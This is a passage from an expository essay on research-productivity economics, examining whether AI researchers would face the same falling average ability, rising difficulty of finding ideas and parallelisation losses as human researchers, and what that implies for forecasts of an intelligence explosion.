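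Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Ekerdt and Wu found that pay spread out by a similar amount among researchers aged 35 or under, so the increase probably isn't due to older researchers earning money from past successes while younger ones struggle to find new ideas. Changes in the pay of different demographic groups don't explain it either. Adjusting earnings for gender, race and Hispanic origin left the estimated fall almost unchanged, at 52.5 per cent.

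Pay could also understate differences in research ability. A university may pay two professors similar salaries although one produces far more important work. *Productivity Beliefs* (2025) instead estimates how productive researchers believe they are from what they would pay for research inputs. It finds that a small number of researchers are far more productive than the rest. If those few would have become researchers anyway, expansion mostly adds people who contribute much less, and average productivity could fall by more than pay suggests. This gap alone doesn't prove that average productivity falls so much, because expansion may also bring in some of the most productive people.

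### Evidence that doesn't depend on pay

Test scores also suggest that the average researcher gets worse as research expands. Ekerdt and Wu compared two groups of young Americans, one first surveyed in 1979 and the other in 1997, who had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test of verbal and mathematical skills. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower average scores in the later group, and their scores varied more. Scores among other workers did not shift in the same way. Positive selection would produce both the lower average and the wider spread in an expanding field, although the test measures general academic skills and not the ability to make discoveries.

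Denmark offers more direct evidence, because a policy change there led to a large increase in PhD places from 2002. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato study this expansion in *Tapping into Talent* (2020), and Ekerdt and Wu report that the average IQ of people starting PhDs dropped substantially as enrolment grew. Because the expansion came from policy, a gradual change in the labour market is less likely to have caused both trends. However, IQ is an imperfect proxy for research ability, and a sudden expansion may lower standards more than gradual growth would. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato conclude that research subsidies achieve less than standard models predict when they draw in less able people, and that such subsidies work better alongside education subsidies.

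Patent records show a decline too. Ekerdt and Wu followed US inventors for ten years after their first patent and counted how often later patents cited their work. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year each patent was granted. They also produced fewer breakthrough patents. Comparing patents from the same year helps separate the quality of the inventors from the difficulty of finding ideas at the time.

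But inventors from different generations who patent in the same year also differ in experience, and the data cannot fully separate the effects of generation and experience. Newer inventors may also need longer to learn what others have already discovered, and so produce less early in their careers even if they are just as able. Some of the decline in citations could therefore result from ideas getting harder to find, the explanation that the composition effect is supposed to replace.

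Publication records support one assumption in the argument, that people who leave research tend to be less able than those who stay. In *Publish or Perish* (2023), Yu, Marschke and colleagues analysed 5.6 million biomedical articles from three decades and found that more able researchers had longer publishing careers. The quality of an individual's work declined with age, but the decline was easy to miss because weaker researchers dropped out. The study covers only biomedicine and doesn't show how the ability of new entrants changed as the field grew.

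### When expansion brings in overlooked talent

Research can also expand by admitting people whom discrimination or poverty used to keep out. Suppose half of the population is barred from research and 1 per cent of the whole population does research. Those researchers are then the top 2 per cent of the people allowed in. If ability is similar in the two halves, opening research to everyone would let the workforce double without lowering its average ability. Average ability therefore depends on how many researchers there are relative to the number of people who have a real chance of becoming one.

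Something like this happened in the United States. Ekerdt and Wu's figures imply that white men made up about 86 per cent of US researchers in 1960 and about 42 per cent in 2021. In a 2019 study of how the US economy allocates talent, Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow argue that falling discrimination raised productivity by letting more people do the work they were best at. In research, falling discrimination would offset some of the composition effect.

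Ekerdt and Wu extended their model to allow for barriers that differ by gender, race and birthplace. They also tested an extreme alternative with no barriers, in which every gap between groups comes from differences in average ability. With groups defined by gender and race, that version gave a fall of 53.1 per cent, close to the main estimate.

Immigration made more difference. The foreign-born share of US researchers rose from about 13 per cent in 1970 to 31 per cent in 2021. The extreme version reduced the estimated fall over those years from 37.6 to 31.7 per cent, but it implies that the average immigrant has more research ability than about 95 per cent of people born in the United States. Ekerdt and Wu consider this implausible and treat the result as a bound at best.

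Unequal access to college is harder to account for. The basic model gives everyone the same cost of college in any given year, so in the model, people who didn't go in 1960 were less able than those who did. But many capable people couldn't afford college or lived far from one. If later expansion brought in people like them, new graduates were closer in ability to existing ones than the model assumes, and average ability fell by less than half. Accounting for barriers by gender and race captures only part of this, since family income also varied widely within each group.

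## What changes if each added AI researcher is as good as the last?

If each added AI researcher is as good as the last, AI research can expand without the fall in average ability that probably accompanied the growth of human research. Estimates of r, the returns to research, would then be too low for AI if they were based on counts of human researchers. Correcting for the fall in ability raises r by 40 to 90 per cent on US data, depending on how fast the number of researchers grew. Equally able researchers can still duplicate each other's work, so the correction does not remove crowding.

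### Adding copies instead of people

The most able people may already have research jobs, so a laboratory that recruits more human researchers may have to hire less able ones. It can add AI researchers by running more copies of the model it already uses, and the thousandth copy has the same abilities as the first.

To see how this affects the idea production function, suppose that average human ability falls as research takes in a larger share of the population. Let N be the number of researchers and L the population, and let average ability be proportional to (N/L)^(−δ), where δ measures how steeply ability falls. Effective research effort is the number of researchers times their average ability:

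S = N × (N/L)^(−δ) = N^(1−δ) × L^δ

The idea production function then becomes

growth rate of A = α × N^(λ(1−δ)) × L^(λδ) × A^(−β)

In a country with a fixed population, progress responds to the number of researchers with an exponent of λ(1 − δ) instead of λ. An economist who counted researchers but ignored their ability would therefore overestimate crowding. But if the population and the number of researchers double together, average ability stays the same and the exponents on N and L sum to λ. Running more copies of an AI is like this kind of population growth, so δ is zero and the exponent is λ.

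Ekerdt and Wu's newest figures imply a δ of about 0.7, since researchers' average ability fell by 52.6 per cent while their share of the workforce nearly tripled. At that rate, recruiting ten times as many researchers from a fixed population would only double effective effort. With λ at 0.75, this would make progress 1.7 times faster, whereas ten times as many equally able copies would make it 5.6 times faster.

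That example extrapolates well beyond the threefold rise in the data. The value of δ also depends on where the new researchers come from. The growth of college education accounts for almost all of the measured fall, so a country that filled new research jobs from its existing graduates would probably see a much smaller fall.

### Does constant ability raise λ or lower β?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes from an earlier draft of Ekerdt and Wu's work that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers. A footnote in the paper attributes about half of the apparent "stepping on toes" effect to a fall in researchers' average ability. The paper's main estimates use a λ of 0.75 for both humans and AI, so it expects AI to speed up progress more than those estimates suggest. Removing half of the gap between 0.75 and 1 would raise λ to about 0.88.

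Ekerdt and Wu themselves correct φ, and so β, rather than λ, for the fall in ability. They explain in their November 2024 draft that the composition effect depends on the share of people in research, while the losses that λ represents depend on the number of researchers. In the July 2026 appendix, they include both λ and φ in one model and find that selection does not change the long-run growth rate, because the composition effect is temporary while crowding is not.

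The footnote's reasoning would still be right for a λ estimated by counting researchers in a country with a nearly constant population. That estimate would really be λ(1 − δ), and the value for AI would be higher. But Bloom and colleagues tried 0.75 as an assumption and did not estimate it this way.

Studies of sudden increases in research are the most likely source of a direct estimate of λ, but the composition effect probably has little influence on their results. A firm that doubles its research staff in a year mostly hires people who already have degrees, and Ekerdt and Wu find only modest differences in ability between typical researchers and those on the verge of leaving research. If a study of a sudden increase finds a low λ, most of the shortfall probably has other causes, some of which could also affect AI.

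Steady growth reveals the ratio of the exponents, whichever of them the fall in ability belongs to:

r = λ/β = growth of A / (growth in number of researchers + growth in average ability)

If the λ of 0.75 represents crowding alone, effective effort grew more slowly than the headcount, and β must be lower than economists thought. If it already includes the fall in ability among added human researchers, the original β was right and λ should be higher for AI. Either correction raises r by the same proportion, but applying both in full would count the fall in ability twice.

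### How far does r rise?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and productivity by 1.25 per cent. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, r is 0.31, and raising λ to 1 lifts it only to 0.42. But the figures in Ekerdt and Wu's May 2024 draft imply that allowing for ability raises r from 0.58 to 1.54, well above the threshold of one for accelerating progress. Ekerdt and Wu do not report r, but it equals 1/(1 − φ) when λ is 1.

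This comparison exaggerates how much depends on the choice of exponent, because the two calculations start from different growth rates. The fall in ability is also larger in the May 2024 draft than in later versions, such as slides from January 2025, which imply an r just above one.

The table applies both corrections to the same data, with average ability falling by 1.2 per cent a year. Its first row uses the growth rates from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The other rows use the two researcher growth rates that Ekerdt and Wu's figures support.

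| Annual growth in researchers | Annual growth in productivity | r with no correction | r if λ rises from 0.75 to 1 | r if β is re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.25% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.07 |

With the growth rates in the first row, the two corrections give almost the same r. Re-estimating β makes more difference in the other rows, where the fall in ability offsets more of the growth in researchers. But r exceeds one only if the number of researchers grew by 2.6 per cent a year, and a rate of 3.1 per cent fits the newest data better. The figure of 1.54 from the May 2024 draft is therefore a poor basis for predicting that AI research would accelerate.

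The choice of exponent still affects how much a sudden expansion achieves, because λ determines the immediate gain and β determines how fast it fades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that ten times faster progress for a decade would require research effort to jump 21.5-fold and then grow by 40 per cent a year, reaching about 620 times today's level by the end.

With either correction, the same method gives much lower requirements. If λ is 1 and β is 2.4, a tenfold jump and growth of 30 per cent a year would be enough, which is a total increase in research effort of about 140-fold. If λ is 0.75 and β is 1.68, the β that gives the 0.45 in the table, the total is about 250-fold, almost twice as much, although r is nearly the same. Neither correction changes the paper's main conclusion, because even in its conservative scenario research effort grows ten-million-fold in the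 decade after AI matches human researchers.

### Equally able researchers can have unequal projects

Equally able researchers can still make unequal contributions. If a laboratory starts with its most promising projects, the thousandth copy of an AI researcher gets a worse project than the first. A human laboratory whose staff were all equally good would have the same problem.

Even if every AI researcher is equally productive, progress can speed up or slow down. Forethought illustrates this with a simple model that starts with one AI researcher and in which each one writes one paper a month. The papers make the AIs more efficient, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number that can run on the same chips. In one version, the first three doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, and therefore 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. In another version, the first doubling also takes 2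 months, but the second takes only 3 papers, and therefore 1.5 months, so progress speeds up.

Researchers also have to keep up with each other. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community in which people either make new discoveries or learn about existing ones. A larger community makes discoveries faster, so its members have to spend more of their time catching up, and returns diminish even if each added researcher is as able as the last. In this model, the number of researchers at the front of the field is roughly the square root of the total, so a community four times as large would have only twice as many at the front. AI copies would face the same constraint unless they could absorb each other's findings much faster than people can.

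Returns could also diminish more steeply as the number of copies grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes an alternative model, credited to Phil Trammell, in which AI researchers take on the most easily divided tasks first. The exponent starts at 0.75 but shrinks as effort grows, because the remaining tasks are harder to split. In this model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth from 1.5 per cent a year to about 20 per cent, even if ideas do not get harder to find. With a constant exponent of 0.75, the same increase would initially make progress about 178,000 times faster. The difference comes from how easily the work can be divided, not from the ability of individual researchers.

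Copying also has the disadvantage that it does not raise the ability of the best researcher. When human research expands because the population grows or barriers fall, it may bring in an exceptional person who solves a problem that no one else could. Repeated attempts by the same model can produce different ideas, but the copies may also make similar errors. In a field where progress depends mostly on a few outstanding people, the total amount of research could therefore be a poor predictor of how fast AI would advance the field.

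### More copies or better models?

AI researchers keep the same average ability only if a laboratory can afford to run each new copy as well as the existing ones. With a fixed amount of computing power, it may have to use a smaller model or give each copy less time to think. Suppose n copies share computing power C equally, and each copy's ability is proportional to its share raised to the power γ. Effective research effort is then

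S = n × (C/n)^γ = n^(1−γ) × C^γ

This equation has the same form as the one for human researchers, with γ in place of δ and computing power in place of population. If a laboratory adds copies faster than it adds computing power, their average ability falls, much as it does when a country recruits more researchers from a fixed population. Average ability stays constant if computing power grows at the same rate as the number of copies, or if better algorithms let equally able copies run on less computing power.

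Running fewer, better copies may sometimes be faster, even when the idea production function predicts faster progress from running more. Suppose a laboratory can run either 1,000 copies or 500 copies that are each 1.8 times as productive. In the function, one researcher who does twice as much work counts as two researchers, so it predicts faster progress from the larger group, which provides 1,000 units of effective effort against 900.

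But two researchers can unknowingly run the same experiment, which is less of a problem for one researcher who works twice as fast. If crowding depends only on the number of copies and λ is 0.75, the 500 better copies make progress about 7 per cent faster. More severe crowding would strengthen the case for better models over more copies.

This trade-off could matter when AI first becomes able to do all AI research, because the systems may be expensive to run. Forethought suggests that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what a human expert does in one second. Ten million of them would then do as much work as a few thousand experts, although Forethought expects running costs to fall quickly as algorithms improve.

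New models can also be better researchers than the ones they replace. Average ability would then rise as AI research expands, whereas it probably fell as human research expanded. This is a separate gain from adding copies of an existing model, and it lowers the r that accelerating progress requires. If doubling A doubles the number of copies and also multiplies each copy's productivity by 2^κ, effective effort with a fixed stock of chips is

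S = c × A^(1+κ)

Progress then accelerates when r is above 1/(1 + κ). For example, if each doubling of A made every copy 19 per cent more productive, κ would be 0.25 and the threshold would fall from 1 to 0.8. Epoch AI's estimate of r for chess software, 0.83, is below 1 but would be just above the new threshold.

A laboratory that uses an efficiency improvement to run a larger model cannot use the same saving to run more copies. But if training becomes more efficient, the laboratory can produce a better model with the same computing power, and if running the model also becomes more efficient, it can run more copies of it.

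Forethought argues that new abilities have done more to make AI useful than cheaper versions of old ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly made an existing level of performance cheaper and faster, while GPT-4 was more capable, and developers have generally been more excited by improvements like GPT-4. If the same holds for research, counting only the number of AI copies would miss much of the gain from better AI. But usefulness to customers may be a poor measure of how much a new model speeds up research.

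### Have AI laboratories diluted their own talent?

Estimates of r for AI software may need a similar correction, because they also come from human research. AI laboratories have grown much faster than the US research workforce as a whole. If they hired the best researchers first, the average ability of their researchers may have fallen, and estimates of r based on headcount would be too low.

Correcting for changes in average ability could alter r substantially. If a laboratory's staff doubles every year and the efficiency of its algorithms doubles every nine months, r is about 1.3. If average ability also falls by 10 per cent a year, effective effort grows only 1.8-fold a year and r rises to about 1.6. With a 20 per cent annual fall, r is about 2. If average ability instead rises by 10 per cent a year, r is about 1.2.

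The average ability of AI researchers could have risen or fallen. High pay and growing interest in AI may have attracted people who would otherwise have been leading physicists or mathematicians. In that case, later recruits could be better than earlier ones.

The answer may also differ between the leading laboratories and the wider field. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people work on AI software, but most neither work on the most advanced systems nor are near the limits of human ability. A leading laboratory could maintain its standards by recruiting the best people from this growing pool, even while the field's average ability falls.

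Epoch AI's estimates for AI-related software and Forethought's estimates for language models do not correct for changes in researchers' ability. For computer vision, Epoch AI measures effort by the number of researchers in the field and gives a median r of 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought acknowledges that researchers' average ability may have changed over the period, which makes the true uncertainty wider than that range.

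Since 1960, the average ability of US researchers has fallen by about 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in their number. If the same happened in computer vision, the median r would rise from 1.4 to about 2.3, and the bottom of the range from 0.8 to about 1.3, which is above the threshold. But the growth of college education caused most of the US decline, and computer vision recruits mainly from existing graduates, so it may not have had a similar decline.

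The estimate for the chess program Stockfish depends less on who does the research, because it measures effort by counting tests instead of people. But if newer contributors proposed worse changes, each test would have achieved less and the estimated r would still be too low. AI laboratories could check for dilution directly by comparing how successive groups of recruits perform on the same research tasks at the same stage of their careers.

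## Do ideas get harder to find more slowly for AI?

Ideas may get harder to find somewhat more slowly for AI than for people, but nobody has estimated β, the difficulty exponent, separately for AI researchers. Part of β comes from the problems themselves, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first and AI has to start with what remains. Another part may come from human researchers needing longer and longer to learn what others have discovered, and AI could avoid some of that extra learning time.

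A modest fall in β would matter more in some fields than in others. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β, so r for chess software, estimated at 0.83, would reach the threshold of one if β fell by 17 per cent. For the US economy, where r is 0.32, β would have to fall by 68 per cent.

### Problems that are just as hard for AI

Chan and colleagues note that researchers have used up many of the easier ideas in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. An AI that takes over research in one of these fields has to work on the problems that remain. If all the difficulty lies in the problems, β is the same for AI as for human researchers.

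The economist Benjamin Jones describes a difficulty in research that better thinking can't remove. Infinitely many theories fit any given set of facts, so scientists need new evidence to choose between them. If testing the next theory required a larger particle accelerator, even a brilliant AI physicist would have to wait for someone to build it.

Some problems may also have a best possible solution. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that diminishing returns in standard growth models work the same way at every scale, so they can slow progress but never stop it. A hard limit, such as the minimum computation needed for a task, would be a further constraint. As A approached such a limit, β would appear to rise, whether humans or AI did the research.

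How hard an idea is to find depends partly on who is looking. An AI that can check a million candidates overnight may easily make many discoveries that people missed. Once it has made them, the remaining ones are hard for AI too, so it could produce a burst of progress without lowering β.

### The burden of knowledge

As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have more to learn before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that they respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, and by specialising more narrowly, which makes them depend on teams.

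He tested this with US patents from 1975 to 1999 and the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The average age at which inventors first patented rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- The chance that an inventor working alone would switch fields between patents fell by about 6 per cent per decade.

Teams were also larger, and inventors more specialised, where patents built on a larger body of earlier patents. Age at first patent hardly varied between fields. In 31 of 36 categories, it was 29. Benjamin Jones's explanation is that people move between fields until the rewards even out, so those in fields with more to learn study for about as long as everyone else but master a smaller share of what is known.

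His growth model shows how this adds to β. Let b be the share of the relevant knowledge that one researcher masters, and suppose b shrinks in proportion to A^(−k) as technology advances. If each researcher's output is proportional to b^s, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β₀) × A^(−sk)

Here β₀ is the difficulty that comes from the problems. The β that economists measure is β₀ + sk, and they can't tell from steady growth how much each part contributes. The sk part is separate from the correction for falling ability, because even equally able people would master a shrinking share of what is known.

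AI changes the second part. A laboratory can copy a trained model together with everything it has learned, so it pays for the training once instead of once per researcher. The model has also learned from more fields than any person. In an April 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones contrasted models trained on text from every field with people, who are stuck near their own expertise. He cited research showing that papers have less impact the further their authors move from their previous work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s.

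Broad knowledge alone does not lower β, though. If an AI masters ten times as much as a person, but its share of all knowledge shrinks at the same rate as a person's, then k is unchanged and the AI's advantage is a level shift. β falls only if the AI's coverage keeps up with growing knowledge better than a person's does. Retraining helps, but between training runs each copy has to look up new findings and can consider only a limited amount of material at once.

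In the patent data, growing teams meant that each patent took about 1.2 per cent more people every year, and inventors' later start took another 0.2 per cent a year off a 35-year career. As a rough estimate, the two together equal a quarter of the 5.3 per cent average annual fall in US research productivity. Removing a quarter of β would raise the US economy's r from 0.32 to about 0.43, still far below one. The same cut would raise the r for chess software from 0.83 to 1.1, although chess programmers may have less to learn than most inventors.

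This calculation overstates the burden if larger teams produce better patents, and understates it if some ideas never occur to anyone because the knowledge they require is split between people who never meet.

AI research may also have a growing burden of knowledge. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) examined 5,186 papers from long-standing AI journals and conferences and 1,422 widely cited preprints. The number of authors and references per paper increased between 1983 and 2023. Harrison suggests that forecasts may understate the effect of AI if they treat it as a substitute for a human researcher, because an AI that could read every relevant paper at once would escape this burden.

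A commenter replied that the trends may reflect changing norms, such as pressure on graduate students to write more papers, and Harrison accepted that the evidence was weak. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* suggests that wasteful scientific institutions could also explain the fall in research productivity. AI researchers would not escape such institutions by learning faster.

### Searching through combinations

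Many discoveries combine existing ideas, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Someone who knows 100 ideas could in principle combine them in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) bases an idea production function on this growth.

In their model, each researcher has access to A^φ of the A ideas that exist. If A is 10,000 and φ is 0.5, that is 100 ideas. Agrawal and colleagues assume that, as the search gets more complex, a researcher's discoveries end up growing only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. The logarithm of 2^(A^φ) is proportional to A^φ, so the model ends up with the familiar equation:

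dA/dt = α × S^λ × A^φ

The exponent φ now measures access to knowledge. AI that helps researchers find relevant work raises φ, which lowers β and raises long-run growth. AI that predicts which combinations will work also speeds up progress, but only for a time, because the model assumes that any such tool eventually loses its advantage as the number of combinations grows. If a tool kept even a slight advantage forever, the growth rate would eventually rise without limit. Agrawal and colleagues made the assumption partly to avoid this result, so their model can't show whether AI's advantage would fade in practice.

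The model also leaves out much of the measured difficulty of finding ideas. Because φ is between 0 and 1, β can't exceed 1, but the published estimate of β for the US economy is 3.1. The model and the estimate are compatible only if a 1 per cent increase in the number of ideas raises productivity by much less than 1 per cent.

Prediction can save a lot of work without changing β. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, describe a search in which a model ranks candidates, such as drug molecules, by their predicted chance of success. Researchers test them in order until one works or the next test is no longer worth its cost. Better predictions put successful candidates nearer the top, but laboratories still need the capacity to test them.

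Suppose the number of candidates doubles each time A doubles, and AI can always rule out 99 per cent of them. If there are 1,000 candidates at first, researchers have to test only 10, and after A doubles they have to test 20 out of 2,000. AI makes the search 100 times shorter, but the search still doubles in length each time A doubles, so this is a level shift. To lower β, AI would have to rule out a growing proportion of candidates, such as 99 per cent at first and 99.5 per cent after the next doubling.

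Predictions might improve this way in fields where each discovery adds useful training data. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect returns to differ between fields. They contrast data-rich biology with physics, where few observations contradict existing theories. β could therefore fall in some fields and stay the same in others.

AI could also make researchers miss useful information. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models AI as a tool that condenses existing knowledge for people to recombine. This lightens the burden of knowledge but may filter out information that later proves valuable. In the model, AI helps when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant. Between those extremes, faster AI progress can slow innovation. This result applies most clearly while people still do the recombining.

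Competition could make research less ambitious. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often but brings larger gains and opens up more opportunities for others. AI makes such combinations relatively easier, but it also helps competitors, so a successful firm has less time to profit before a rival replaces it. Beyond a certain degree of automation, firms may therefore go back to safer combinations of similar ideas.

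In the baseline simulation, firms are most ambitious when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks. Knowledge growth keeps rising with further automation because discoveries come more often. In another version, distant combinations bring larger gains and more opportunities, and firms crowd each other less. Ambition then peaks at about 25 per cent automation, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70 per cent.

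Bazzichi and colleagues chose illustrative values for the model, so neither peak is a forecast. Growth slows in this model because firms choose less ambitious projects, which a laboratory without close rivals would have less reason to do. Ideas do not get harder to find, because a given discovery raises A by the same percentage however high A already is, which is equivalent to a β of zero.

Evidence on how AI changes the direction of research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 per cent. They also cite evidence that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, led biologists to do more research on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

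### Effort spread over more products

Another school of growth theory attributes falling research productivity to a growing number of products. In these "second-wave" models, a fixed number of researchers can keep improving a product at a constant percentage rate. But as the population grows, firms develop more products, so each product gets no more researchers than before.

Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products, and later 1,000 researchers work on 100 products. Each product still has 10 researchers and improves as fast as before. An economist who looked only at the totals would see ten times as many researchers achieving the same rate of improvement, and might conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

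In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell explains that innovators in these models create new products because they need a monopoly to recover their costs. AI researchers might coordinate better, since they wouldn't leave to found a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do, and a firm could assign all its copies to a few products. If β is close to zero for each product, concentrating research this way could make growth much faster, even if the AI researchers were no smarter or more numerous than people. But the firms that own the AIs might still want separate products.

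Trammell thinks it much less plausible that growth has been so inefficient all along. If it had been, any country, or even a large firm, could have grown explosively by focusing its research on fewer products. Nearly all second-wave models even imply that shrinking the range of products fast enough would produce unlimited output in almost no time. Alwyn Young's 1998 model is the exception because it assumes that extra researchers add very little to progress on any one product, a limit that would also apply to AI researchers.

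Bloom and colleagues' case studies of chips and crops also count against a β of zero. Second-wave theorists can reply that entrepreneurs replace a product with a new one once it gets too hard to improve. That could keep the whole economy growing even though individual products do get harder to improve. Trammell guesses that growing difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long fall in research productivity.

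### Do AI breakthroughs show that β is lower?

AI has made rapid progress on some problems that people were solving very slowly. Besides AlphaFold, Benjamin Jones gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew. These successes show that AI can search some fields far faster than people can, but not that β is lower, because a level shift would also produce rapid progress at first.

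The table shows the speed of progress under each of the two possibilities, with constant research effort, relative to that of human researchers at the moment AI takes over.

| Doublings of A since AI took over | People, β = 1 | AI with ten times the α, β = 1 | AI with the same α, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
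| 8 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The AI with the higher α stays ahead for more than six doublings, even though its progress slows as steeply as human progress does. A sudden run of breakthroughs is therefore explained at least as well by a higher α as by a lower β.

When AI solves a mathematical problem that has been open for decades, the problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty, since few people may have worked on it seriously. How the AI solved it is more informative. A proof that joins methods from distant fields would suggest that AI is less constrained by the burden of knowledge, whereas a proof that took an enormous number of attempts might only show that AI can make many more attempts than people can. Mathematics also needs no physical experiments, so success there may not carry over to fields that do, such as drug development.

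A better test would track how much effort each further advance takes. Researchers would have to use the same AI model throughout, because improving models could keep results coming steadily even as advances got harder to find. They would also have to count failed attempts, which get less publicity than successes. Cunningham and colleagues list returns to research outside periods of steady growth among the things economists still need to measure.

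Without such measurements, economists have to choose how to represent AI in their models. In the model in Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI can take over more research tasks and perform them better, but it can't change the exponent on past progress. Yet Jones also suggests that AI may overcome human creative limits by pooling knowledge from many fields. If that advantage grows as knowledge accumulates, a model with a fixed exponent would not capture that growth.

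### Feedback that leaves β unchanged

Automation can also offset diminishing returns without making ideas easier to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one area of research makes research in other areas more productive.

They identify two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software, for example, helps AI design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers to improve the software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Co-author Anton Korinek discusses the work in the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*, whose description divides the feedback into software, hardware and general technology.

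A simplified version with only software and chips shows how this works. Suppose AI does all the research in both areas, and effective research effort in each is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip efficiency. If effort grows steadily at a rate g, software efficiency grows at g times the r for software, and chip efficiency at g times the r for chips. Effort is proportional to the product of the two, so it should grow at

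(r for software + r for chips) × g

If the two values of r add up to more than one, effort grows faster than the steady rate we assumed, and progress accelerates. With an r of 0.75 for software and 0.4 for chips, the sum is 1.15, so the two areas together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

β has not changed in either area. At a given technology level, the same research effort achieves exactly what it did before, but effort now grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty. Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which reaches a singularity within six years, relies on this feedback and not on ideas being easier for AI to find. If β were also lower for AI, r would be higher in each area and weaker feedback would be enough.

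## Can many AI researchers divide work better than many humans?

AI researchers can share information and work more easily than people can, which should raise λ, the parallelisation exponent. But copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas, which lowers it. The few experiments that allow a rough calculation give a λ of about 0.4 to 0.5 for groups of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes 0.75. The experimental estimates may not apply to research, because the agents worked mostly on programming and benchmark problems. λ could also change, because developers are still changing how such groups coordinate.

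### Where groups of researchers lose effort

In growth models such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the usual explanation for a λ below 1 is duplicated work. Larger groups also lose effort to communication, training newcomers, secrecy between rivals and less promising projects.

People duplicate work partly because they can't see what others have tried. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that scientists usually publish only their final successes, whereas AI agents record every dead end by default. Other copies can read those records before choosing an experiment. Wen and colleagues tried several ways of sharing findings between agents, and copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked best. Agents that could only query a database missed findings they didn't know to look for.

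When everyone in a group talks to everyone else, communication takes more of each person's time as the group grows. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) compares such a group with a hierarchy. If each link between two people takes 5 per cent of their time, communication takes half of everyone's time in a fully connected group of 11, and all of it in a group of 21. In a hierarchy, the average share stays below 10 per cent however large the group gets. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents.

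In Avalon-M1, a lead agent hires up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same model and share files and a message board. In long tasks, coordination took 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight. This pattern fits a hierarchy much better than a fully connected group. If every agent was busy, then as the group grew from two agents to nine, including the lead, the time left for other work rose from the equivalent of 1.76 agents to 6.3. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.85, so coordination time alone would not make λ very low. Groups that barely coordinated scored below average, so some coordination was worth the time.

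AI's advantage is probably largest in training newcomers. Trammell notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a new copy can start with the same weights (the numbers that store what a model learned in training) and context (the material it is working from) as an experienced one. A copy can also read its colleagues' code and experiment logs immediately, while a human recruit needs time and colleagues' help to catch up. If the time saved per researcher is the same in a group of any size, the saving is a level shift. It raises λ only if newcomers take longer to train in larger human groups, which seems likely because they have more colleagues and more existing work to get to know.

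Secrecy between companies is harder for AI to remove. If four companies secretly do the same research, three-quarters of their combined effort is wasted whether each has a thousand researchers or a million, so the loss lowers α but not λ. Secrecy lowers λ only if the number of rivals grows with the amount of research, as it can when human researchers leave to found competitors. A company that expands by running more copies of its AI adds research without adding rivals, although the copies may still repeat work that other companies keep secret.

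Additional AI researchers, like additional human researchers, have to take on weaker projects once the best ones are gone. Better coordination could even make returns diminish faster, because a laboratory that reliably starts with its best projects gains less from later ones. A laboratory that picked projects at random would progress more slowly at first, but its hundredth project would be as good on average as its first.

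### Do copies have the same ideas?

People working separately often have different ideas because they have had different teachers and read different things, but copies of a model have all had the same training. Trammell argues that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Model copies would have much the same biases, so they would tend to overlook the same possibilities.

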